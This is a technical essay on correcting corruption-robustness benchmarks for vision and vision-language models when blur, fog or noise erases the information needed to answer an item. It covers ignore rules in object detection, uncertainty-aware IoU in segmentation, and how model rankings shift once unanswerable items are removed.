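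Glass blur gives safer evidence of fragility. On MMBench, it lowers scores by an average of 8.1 points at its mildest setting but only about 5.7 at its strongest. Stronger blur is very unlikely to preserve more of the information needed to answer the questions, so at least 2.4 points of the drop at the mildest setting are probably due to fragility.

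## How can the correction be made in detection and segmentation?

A researcher can keep or drop a question about a blurred photograph because it is a single item. In detection every object is an item, and in segmentation every pixel is one. A photograph of a foggy street may show a nearby bus clearly but retain no trace of a pedestrian at the far end. Dropping the photograph would discard the bus too. Keeping it would give a miss to every detector that draws no box around the pedestrian, because a detector cannot output "cannot tell" for a single object.

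### How the scores count boxes

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box has the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to the left, the boxes share three quarters of a box and together cover one and a quarter, so the IoU is 0.6. A prediction counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

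Recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Detectors give each box a confidence, and keeping less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, as Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) explain in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*. If fog erases 40% of the objects, a detector that finds all the others with no false alarms has an average precision of about 60%.

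COCO's main score averages the results for ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Blur can leave an object recognisable but make its edges uncertain, and the same error in position lowers IoU more for small objects. A box shifted 4 pixels sideways has an IoU of 0.78 for a person 32 pixels wide, which fails four of the ten thresholds, and 0.96 for a bus 200 pixels wide, which passes them all. Part of a drop at strict thresholds can therefore come from lost information about position, even if everyone can see the object. Reporting the score at 0.5 separately reduces this problem.

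### Ignoring lost objects

A researcher can mark the erased objects as "ignore", so that neither finding nor missing them affects the score. COCO already does this for crowds. Its annotators label about ten objects of one kind in an image and may draw a single large box around the rest (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2024, *Rethinking Annotation for Object Detection*). The evaluation excludes that box.

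Suppose a foggy photograph has labels for a bus, two cars, a cyclist and a pedestrian, and the fog has erased the cyclist and the pedestrian. Detector P draws four boxes. Three match the labels for the bus, one car and the erased pedestrian. The fourth is around a signpost, which P classifies as a person. Detector Q draws the same boxes except the one around the pedestrian.

| Treatment of the erased objects | P: recall | P: precision | Q: recall | Q: precision |
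|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as usual | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% | 2/5 = 40% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Ignored | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Boxes deleted from the labels | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% |

P and Q do equally well on the visible objects, and only the ignore rule gives them equal scores. If the labels are deleted, P's box around the pedestrian counts as a false alarm, even though the pedestrian was there. P may have guessed, or it may have used a faint signal that people can't see. Deletion would therefore penalise detectors that use information in the image that the annotators missed.

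Under the ignore rule, the scoring program should match each predicted box to the visible objects first. Otherwise, a correct box around a visible car might count as a match for an erased car behind it and drop out of the score. The rule also doesn't penalize false alarms inside an ignored area, so the area should be no larger than the object's original box.

As with questions, the clean score has to leave out the same items as the corrupted score. In the earlier example where blur erased every small object, two detectors with no fragility had rPCs of 60% and 82%. When the small objects are ignored in both the clean and the blurred images, each detector has an rPC of 100%.

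### Which objects has the corruption erased?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how accurately people detect or segment objects in synthetically corrupted images. Existing experiments on corruption asked people to classify whole images or answer questions about them, so they don't provide a human ceiling for bounding boxes or object outlines.

The closest results come from clean or very small images. Hosoya and colleagues had one of their own team carefully draw boxes on 500 clean COCO images, then scored him against the official labels as if he were a detector. He did better than EfficientDet-D7, a leading detector at the time, on medium and large objects, but no better on small ones, where his accuracy was very poor. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes in COCO's own labels. Either way, a person's failure to find a small object in a blurred image can show that the blur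 erased it only if people can find the object in the clean image.

People can recognise many objects in poor images if they see the whole scene. Torralba (2009) reports in *How many pixels make an image?* that observers could name four or five objects in scenes of 32 by 32 pixels with 80% accuracy, even though some of the objects were unrecognisable in isolation. That figure doesn't show how many other objects they missed. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) also found that people recognise objects in low-resolution images quite reliably when they have context. But context alone, with the object's appearance hidden, gave about the same accuracy as appearance alone. Annotators should therefore see the whole corrupted image rather than a crop. As with questions, a second group should see the image with the object covered.

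Detection also requires people to search the image, which answering a question doesn't. Annotators often overlook small objects when searching, so a miss doesn't show that the corruption erased the object. One solution is to point to a location in the corrupted image and ask what is there, including some empty locations so that pointing doesn't reveal that an object is present. Comparing detectors with people on the full task would also require people to draw boxes without hints. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) offers a model for this in its experiment on solar panels in aerial images, which scores single annotators and groups of three by precision and recall.

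### Results by object size

Until such labels exist, researchers can report results separately by object size, which needs no new annotation. COCO counts an object as small if its area is below 32 × 32 pixels, as medium up to 96 × 96, and as large above that. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports average precision for all three sizes on corrupted COCO images.

When scores drop mainly for small objects, some of those objects may have disappeared from the image. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) observed this pattern in *ACDC*, a set of 4,006 driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They trained a separate copy of the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ for each condition. IoU for people was 53.5% in fog, 67.4% at night, 70.8% in rain and 78.2% in snow. Riders and bicycles also had their lowest scores in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that fog lowers the contrast of distant figures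 that already cover few pixels.

As with the Cityscapes detection results, this doesn't show how much of the loss was avoidable. Size is also only loosely related to visibility. At night, a distant traffic light covers few pixels but is easy to see, while a dark car parked nearby can be invisible.

Small objects are also hard to detect before any corruption. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) estimates the highest attainable average precision on clean COCO images at 63.5% for small objects and 81.6% for medium ones. A more accurate classifier would raise these estimates, but they suggest that a perfect score is the wrong standard for small objects even on clean images. Size groups would be more informative if combined with the ignore rule. Researchers could then report the share of erased objects in each group and the score on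 the remaining objects.

### Uncertainty-aware IoU

In segmentation, the IoU for a class such as "building" is the number of pixels the model correctly labels as building, divided by the number that are building, are labeled as building by the model, or both. The usual overall score is the average IoU over all classes.

*Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019), by the same three researchers as *ACDC*, introduced a version of IoU for images that are partly unreadable. An annotator first looks at a night photograph alone and labels the regions she can classify with certainty. All other regions are "invalid". She then labels the photograph again using a daytime picture taken from almost the same position, which lets her classify many of the invalid regions too. Anything still unclear is left out of the evaluation.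 In 151 night photographs of Zurich, 56.7 million of the 272.2 million labelled pixels, or 21%, were invalid. For 20 of the photographs, which different people annotated twice, the annotations agreed on whether a pixel was invalid for 95% of pixels.

The model may also mark pixels as invalid. For each class, let TP be the number of pixels the model labels correctly, FP the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN the number that belong to the class but get another class label. Among the pixels of the class that the model marks as invalid, TI counts those that the annotator also marked as invalid and FI counts the others. The uncertainty-aware IoU is

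$$\text{UIoU} = \frac{TP+TI}{TP+TI+FP+FN+FI}$$

Suppose 100 pixels show a building, and 40 of them are too dark for the annotator to read. The model labels 55 of the 60 readable pixels correctly. Of the 40 dark ones, it labels 10 correctly and 30 as sky, and it makes no other building errors. Its ordinary IoU for building is 65%. If it marks the 40 dark pixels as invalid instead, its UIoU is 95%. The score for sky also improves, because 30 false positives disappear. If it marks all 100 pixels as invalid, its UIoU for building is still 40%, even though it has recognised nothing.

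UIoU therefore combines recognition of readable pixels with abstention on unreadable ones. To measure fragility alone, a researcher could apply the ignore rule to the dark pixels, which gives 55 out of 60, or 92%, whatever the model does with them. UIoU also gives full credit for a correct class on an invalid pixel, whereas the earlier section's scoring rule for questions penalised such guesses.

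### How methods compared under UIoU

Most segmentation networks give each pixel a probability for every class. Sakaridis and colleagues mark a pixel as invalid if its highest probability is below a threshold, and they calculate UIoU for a range of thresholds. At the lowest threshold, no pixel is marked invalid and UIoU equals IoU. They prove that some threshold gives a UIoU above IoU if the model is always less confident on invalid pixels than on valid ones and misclassifies at least one invalid pixel.

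On the Zurich photographs, RefineNet, trained on daytime images, had an IoU of 28.5%. Two methods that adapt it to nighttime images, DMAda and GCMA, had 32.1% and 42.0%. At its best threshold, each method's UIoU was about 3 points higher than its IoU, and the three ranked in the same order at every threshold. The extended study, *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020), added MGCDA, an improved version of GCMA with an IoU of 42.5%. MGCDA's UIoU was slightly higher than GCMA's at low thresholds but much lower at high ones, because its confidence on readable regions was relatively low.

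An invalid pixel is one that an annotator can't label with certainty, but it may still contain information. Night sky, for example, is often hard to tell from dark buildings. On the same photographs, DMAda had an IoU of 0.4% for sky and GCMA had 32.1%. GCMA may have learned that sky is usually at the top of the picture, or used differences in brightness that people don't notice.

In *ACDC*, Sakaridis and colleagues average UIoU over all thresholds, so that the result doesn't depend on choosing one. They also replace the model's confidence with the annotators' own record of invalid pixels, which shows what perfect abstention would achieve. These are the results for DeepLabv3+:

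| Condition | No abstention | Abstention by model confidence | Perfect abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 68.7 | 66.4 | 73.1 |
| Night | 59.2 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Rain | 73.5 | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| Snow | 70.5 | 67.9 | 72.0 |

The gain from perfect abstention measures how many points the network loses to errors on pixels that annotators couldn't label. It is 7.9 points at night and only 1.5 in rain and snow. Since a better network might label some of these pixels correctly, 7.9 points probably overestimates the information loss at night. The other 32.9 points of the shortfall come from errors on pixels that people could label, although some of those errors would occur in clear daylight too.

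Letting the model abstain on low-confidence pixels lowered DeepLabv3+'s average score across confidence thresholds in every condition. Across three networks and four conditions, it raised the average only once, by half a point. The 3-point gain in the Zurich study is compatible with this because it was measured at the best threshold, while the average includes thresholds so high that the model marks many readable pixels as invalid.

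Annotating an *ACDC* image took 3.3 hours on average, and the team had to drive every route again in good weather. The procedure would take much less work with synthetic corruption, because the clean original matches the corrupted copy pixel for pixel and already has labels. Annotators would only have to mark what they can recognise in the corrupted copy.

### Detectors that recognise a damaged image

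A segmentation model gives an output for every pixel, so it can mark any part of the image as invalid. A detector reports only the boxes it draws, so an empty result may mean an empty road or an unreadable picture. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss et al., 2026) addresses this by adding a small network that estimates how damaged the image is. The network learns to give different photographs similar descriptions if they have the same damage, and different descriptions if they don't. An image's score is the distance between its description and the average description of clean images. The user sets a threshold that only a chosen share of clean images would exceed.

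On corrupted COCO images, the score for one detector, YOLOv10-m, ranked a damaged image above a clean one 88.6% of the time at the mildest severity and 97.1% at the strongest. Guessing would give 50%. The best score based on detection confidence reached only about 78% at the strongest severity. For real heavy rain, snow and fog, results ranged from 64% to 97%, depending on the dataset and on whether training had included synthetic weather.

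A driver-assistance system can use such a score to decide when to distrust an empty result, take another picture or switch to a different model. The score covers the whole image, so it can't identify the lost objects. It also reacts strongly to mild damage that leaves most objects easy to see, and Becker and colleagues themselves say that it doesn't predict whether the detector will fail. A detector that abstained whenever the score was high would report neither the bus nor the pedestrian.

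Oksuz and colleagues let detectors reject whole images in a test that applies 15 corruption types at severities 1, 3 and 5. They penalize a detector for rejecting an image at severity 1 or 3, but not at severity 5, because the image "might not contain enough cues" for reliable detection. A detector that accepts a severity-5 image still gets a score for its boxes. This is a reasonable allowance for lost information, but it depends on the severity setting and not on what is visible. A fragile detector can reject a severity-5 image without penalty even when every car is visible, while a detector that accepts a severity-3 image still gets a miss for a pedestrian who has disappeared.

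Adapting UIoU to detection would avoid both errors. A detector would mark the areas of an image that it can't read. It would get credit for each erased object in those areas and a miss for each visible one.

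## Do model rankings change once the correction is made?

Removing unanswerable items changes every model's score, but not always the ranking. Under a single corruption setting, the ranking by plain accuracy stays the same if all the models guess equally well on the unanswerable items. The ranking can change when researchers divide by clean accuracy, when some models guess better than others, or when a benchmark averages over corruptions that destroy different shares of the answers. Nobody seems to have published accuracy rankings from before and after filtering corrupted items for answerability, so the available evidence comes from rankings that changed for related reasons.

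### When the order stays the same

Under one corruption at one severity, let $u$ be the share of items that are unanswerable, $a$ a model's accuracy on the answerable items, and $g$ its accuracy on the rest, where it can only guess. Its score is

$$A_{\text{corr}} = (1-u)\,a + u\,g$$

If two models have the same guessing rate, the guessing terms cancel and the difference between their scores is

$$A_1 - A_2 = (1-u)(a_1-a_2)$$

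The factor $1-u$ is positive and the same for both models, so the model that leads on the answerable items also leads on the whole test, but by less. If 40% of items are unanswerable, a 10-point lead on the answerable items becomes a 6-point lead on the whole test, which is harder to distinguish from chance.

This gives researchers a way to check a human filter. If filtering changes the models' ranking by plain accuracy under a single setting, either the models guess differently or some of the removed items were answerable. The second explanation is plausible because networks can classify some images that people can't.

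### Ratios to the clean score

Suppose 60% of items are still answerable, and both models guess the other 40% with 25% accuracy.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on answerable items | 80% | 52% |
| Accuracy on all corrupted items | 58.0% | 41.2% |
| rPC on all items | 0.644 | 0.687 |
| rPC on answerable items | 0.889 | 0.867 |

B has a higher rPC than A on the whole test but a lower one on the answerable items. Guessing adds 10 percentage points to each model's corrupted score, which is equal to 17% of B's clean score but only 11% of A's. With these figures, B overtakes A once more than about 14% of the items are unanswerable. If guessing never succeeded, B would stay behind A whatever the share of unanswerable items.

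The last row assumes that each model's clean accuracy is the same on the kept items as on the whole test. That may be wrong, because items that survive corruption tend to be easier. If A got 95% of the kept items right on clean images and B still got 60%, A's ratio would be 0.842 and B would remain ahead.

Shi and colleagues subtract the guessing rate before dividing, which prevents this kind of reversal. The adjusted ratio is 0.508 for A and 0.463 for B on all items, and 0.846 for A and 0.771 for B on the answerable ones. Including the unanswerable items multiplies both models' ratios by the same factor, $1-u$, so the order doesn't change. A ranking by points lost is still biased against A, which has more correct answers to lose.

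Bench-C, a benchmark by Sui and colleagues, shows how much guessing can matter among real models. They report accuracy and relative robustness (the same ratio as rPC) for 13 vision-language models. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest accuracy on corrupted images, 55.2%, but the lowest relative robustness, 0.828. Emu3-Chat has the lowest accuracy, 31.1%, but the fourth-highest relative robustness, 0.884. The rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.46, where 1 means they agree completely and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

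If random guessing gets 25% of the questions right, subtracting that rate first raises the correlation to 0.57. Qwen2.5-VL moves from last place to seventh, and Emu3-Chat from fourth to last. The chance level is uncertain because the questions come from six datasets, but a level of 20% also gives a positive correlation of 0.41. Emu3-Chat's rank is imprecise because its clean accuracy is only 10 points above 25%. Even so, guessing evidently accounts for much of the weaker models' apparent robustness.

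### Models that guess differently

The ranking by plain accuracy can also change if the models have different guessing rates. The model that is better on answerable items ranks lower when its lead on those items, multiplied by $1-u$, is smaller than the other model's guessing advantage, multiplied by $u$.

The correction might reverse the order of two models in the MMBench results that Saxena and colleagues report. Under the strongest upsampling, Molmo2-4B scores 55.4% and Molmo2-8B scores 54.5%. Without any image, they score 44.9% and 40.0%. If half the upsampled items are unanswerable, and the models guess on them as they do without an image, their accuracies on the other half are 65.9% and 69.0%. Molmo2-8B would then rank above Molmo2-4B, while the other seven models would keep their places. However, the original gap is only about eight questions, and we are assuming that half the items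 are unanswerable.

Uncorrected scores particularly disadvantage a model that abstains on unreadable images. On a test with four options per item and 40% unanswerable items, it scores 10 percentage points lower than an equally good model that guesses at random on those items. Removing the unanswerable items would make their scores equal.

### Corruptions that destroy different shares of the answers

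Benchmarks usually average over many corruptions. In the next example, blur leaves 20% of the items answerable and noise leaves 90%. Both models guess with 25% accuracy.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, answerable items | 70% | 60% |
| Noise, answerable items | 80% | 84% |
| mPC on all items | 54.3% | 55.1% |
| Answerable items, each corruption counted equally | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Answerable items, all pooled together | 78.2% | 79.6% |

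F leads on the original test because unanswerable items hide most of E's advantage under blur. After the correction, the ranking depends on the averaging method. E leads if blur and noise count equally, but F still leads if all the kept items are pooled, because few of them are blurred. If the models guess equally well, pooling can never change the order by mPC, since each corruption has the same relative weight as before. Equal weights suit a researcher who cares about each corruption equally, but the blur score then depends on relatively few items.

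Reweighting the categories of image change could alter some rankings but not others. Saxena and colleagues also report mCE on MMBench for ten such categories. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score and Qwen3-VL-8B the second best in all ten, so no reweighting could change their ranks. Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-8B could change places, because Qwen3-VL-4B is ahead on noise (69.1 against 79.7) and blur (76.3 against 81.1) but slightly behind on weather (79.1 against 77.9) and on added text, watermarks and borders (76.6 against 75.8). These category scores still include any unanswerable items.

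### Reorderings when mild corruption is included

Shen and colleagues found that some models changed order when they replaced ImageNet-C's fixed severities with an even average over the range of visual change. For example, they compared two ResNet-50 networks, SIN, which was trained only on stylized photographs, and SIN_IN_IN, which was also trained on ordinary ones. Under Gaussian noise, SIN is more accurate on ImageNet-C, but SIN_IN_IN has the higher average over the full range.

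The new score also separated two versions of NoisyMix, a training method for improving corruption robustness. They have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the version labeled NoisyMix_new does better over the full range.

Shen and colleagues attribute both results to ImageNet-C's lack of mild Gaussian noise. ImageNet-C covers 43.6% of the range of visual change, while their own test set covers 87.2%. For example, one network might get 60% of mildly noisy images and 40% of very noisy ones right, while another gets 75% and 35%. The first would score higher on a test with only very noisy images (40% to 35%), but the second would score higher if both noise levels counted equally (55% to 50%).

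Shen and colleagues' test set still includes unanswerable images, which are too noisy for anyone to recognise, although these have less weight because there are more mild ones. The two reorderings therefore show that rankings depend on the mix of severities, but not what would happen if people filtered the images within each severity.

HMRI, the index that compares a model with people, is closer to a correction for information loss. Under one corruption, it divides every model's result by the same human area. It can therefore rank models differently from the plain area only if one of them is more accurate than people somewhere in the range. Shen and colleagues give both scores for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for SIN:

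| Corruption | ResNet-50's area | SIN's area | ResNet-50's HMRI | SIN's HMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 0.532 | 0.522 | 0.635 | 0.624 |
| Frost | 0.429 | 0.423 | 0.521 | 0.512 |
| Glass blur | 0.468 | 0.334 | 0.569 | 0.407 |

The order is the same in all three cases, but it changes for median blur and frost when the score is prediction consistency, the share of corrupted images that a network classifies the same way as the clean versions. SIN is ahead on that measure, 0.605 to 0.573 for median blur and 0.513 to 0.473 for frost. Consistency also counts repeated wrong answers, so these reversals don't mean that SIN recognises more of the corrupted images.

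### mCE and relative corruption error

Saxena and colleagues report mCE and mean relative corruption error (RCE), which divides the drop in score by the model's gain over its no-image baseline. The table ranks their nine models on each metric, with 1 as the best and an equals sign marking ties.

| Model | MMBench, mCE | MMBench, mean RCE | MMMU-Pro, mCE | MMMU-Pro, mean RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
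| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Molmo2-8B | 4 | 3 | 7= | 2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 5 | 5 | 7= | 4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The rank correlation between the two scores follows from the differences $d$ between each model's two ranks. For $n$ models without ties, it is

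$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On MMBench the squared differences add up to 16, which gives a correlation of 0.87. On MMMU-Pro they add up to 141.5, which gives a correlation of −0.18. With only nine models, a correlation needs to be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to be clearly different from zero, so the MMMU-Pro result is compatible with no relationship. It also depends heavily on Gemma-3-12B, which is last on both scores. Without that model, the correlation is about −0.7.

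Saxena and colleagues write that the InternVL3.5 models have better RCE but worse mCE. Their tables don't support this. On MMBench, the three models rank in the bottom four on both scores. On MMMU-Pro, they rank first, third and fourth by mCE but fifth, sixth and eighth by mean RCE.

The disagreement between mCE and mean RCE comes from subtracting the clean score, and the no-image baseline causes hardly any of it. Multiplying a model's mean RCE by its visual gain gives the average number of points it loses. On MMMU-Pro, ranking the models by points lost gives the same order as ranking them by mean RCE. On MMBench, only Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-4B swap places. The ranking by mCE largely follows clean accuracy, with a correlation of 0.85 on both datasets. On MMMU-Pro, models with higher clean accuracy tend to lose more points, so they do well on mCE and badly on mean RCE.

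Small visual gains also make the MMMU-Pro ranking by RCE unstable. Molmo2-8B, for example, gains only 7.4 points from the images. The published scores suggest that the results cover 324 questions. If so, two more correct answers on the clean images would raise its mean RCE from 1.0% to 8.6% and move it from second place to fifth, even with the same answers on the corrupted images.

On MMBench, information loss probably has little effect on the overall ranking. Qwen3-VL-30B loses only 3.5% of its visual gain on average. If the unanswerable items are typical of the test, and the model guesses on them as it does without an image, they make up at most about 3.5% of all corrupted items. They may be concentrated in a few settings, such as upsampling, which may have cropped away most of the picture. Leaving out all three upsampling settings lowers every model's mean RCE but doesn't change the order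 of the nine models.

### The missing experiment

The closest published analysis for image classification is by Xu and colleagues, who excluded the 11 conditions in which people did no better than chance and ranked models separately under moderate and severe distortion. Convolutional networks ranked above vision transformers under moderate distortion and below them under severe distortion, while vision-language models ranked high under both. But these rankings are based on how closely a model's errors resemble people's, so they don't show which model is most accurate. Excluding whole conditions also removes any readable images in those conditions and keeps unreadable ones elsewhere.

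Small differences in such rankings may be due to chance. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated confidence intervals for one of the two measures of error similarity that Xu and colleagues use. They resampled the existing trials with replacement many times and repeated the calculation on each sample. The difference between people and models remained, but many published differences between models were not statistically significant.

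A direct test of the correction would start with a random sample of corrupted items, each from a different photograph. People would judge whether each item is answerable, and every model would answer it in corrupted form, in clean form and without the image. The researcher would then rank the models by mPC, rPC and mCE, first on all the items and then on only those people judged answerable. The test should include both weak and strong models, because rPC rankings are most likely to reverse when clean accuracies differ widely.

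Removing items at random would also make some closely matched models swap places. The researcher should therefore remove the same number of items at random from each condition, many times, and count how many pairs of models swap each time. Swaps are evidence that answerability matters only if the correction produces more of them than random removal typically does. Resampling the photographs, as Klein and colleagues did with trials, would show which individual swaps are reliable.

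If a model is clearly more accurate on the removed items with the images than without them, the images still contain information that people missed. Removing those items would be unfair to that model, and any resulting change in rank would not be a correction for information loss.

The work required would be moderate. Five judgments on each of 2,400 items would come to 12,000, about a sixth of the number Shen and colleagues collected for corrupted images. If 60% of the items are answerable, 1,440 remain. For two models that differ in correctness on 15% of these, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be about two percentage points.
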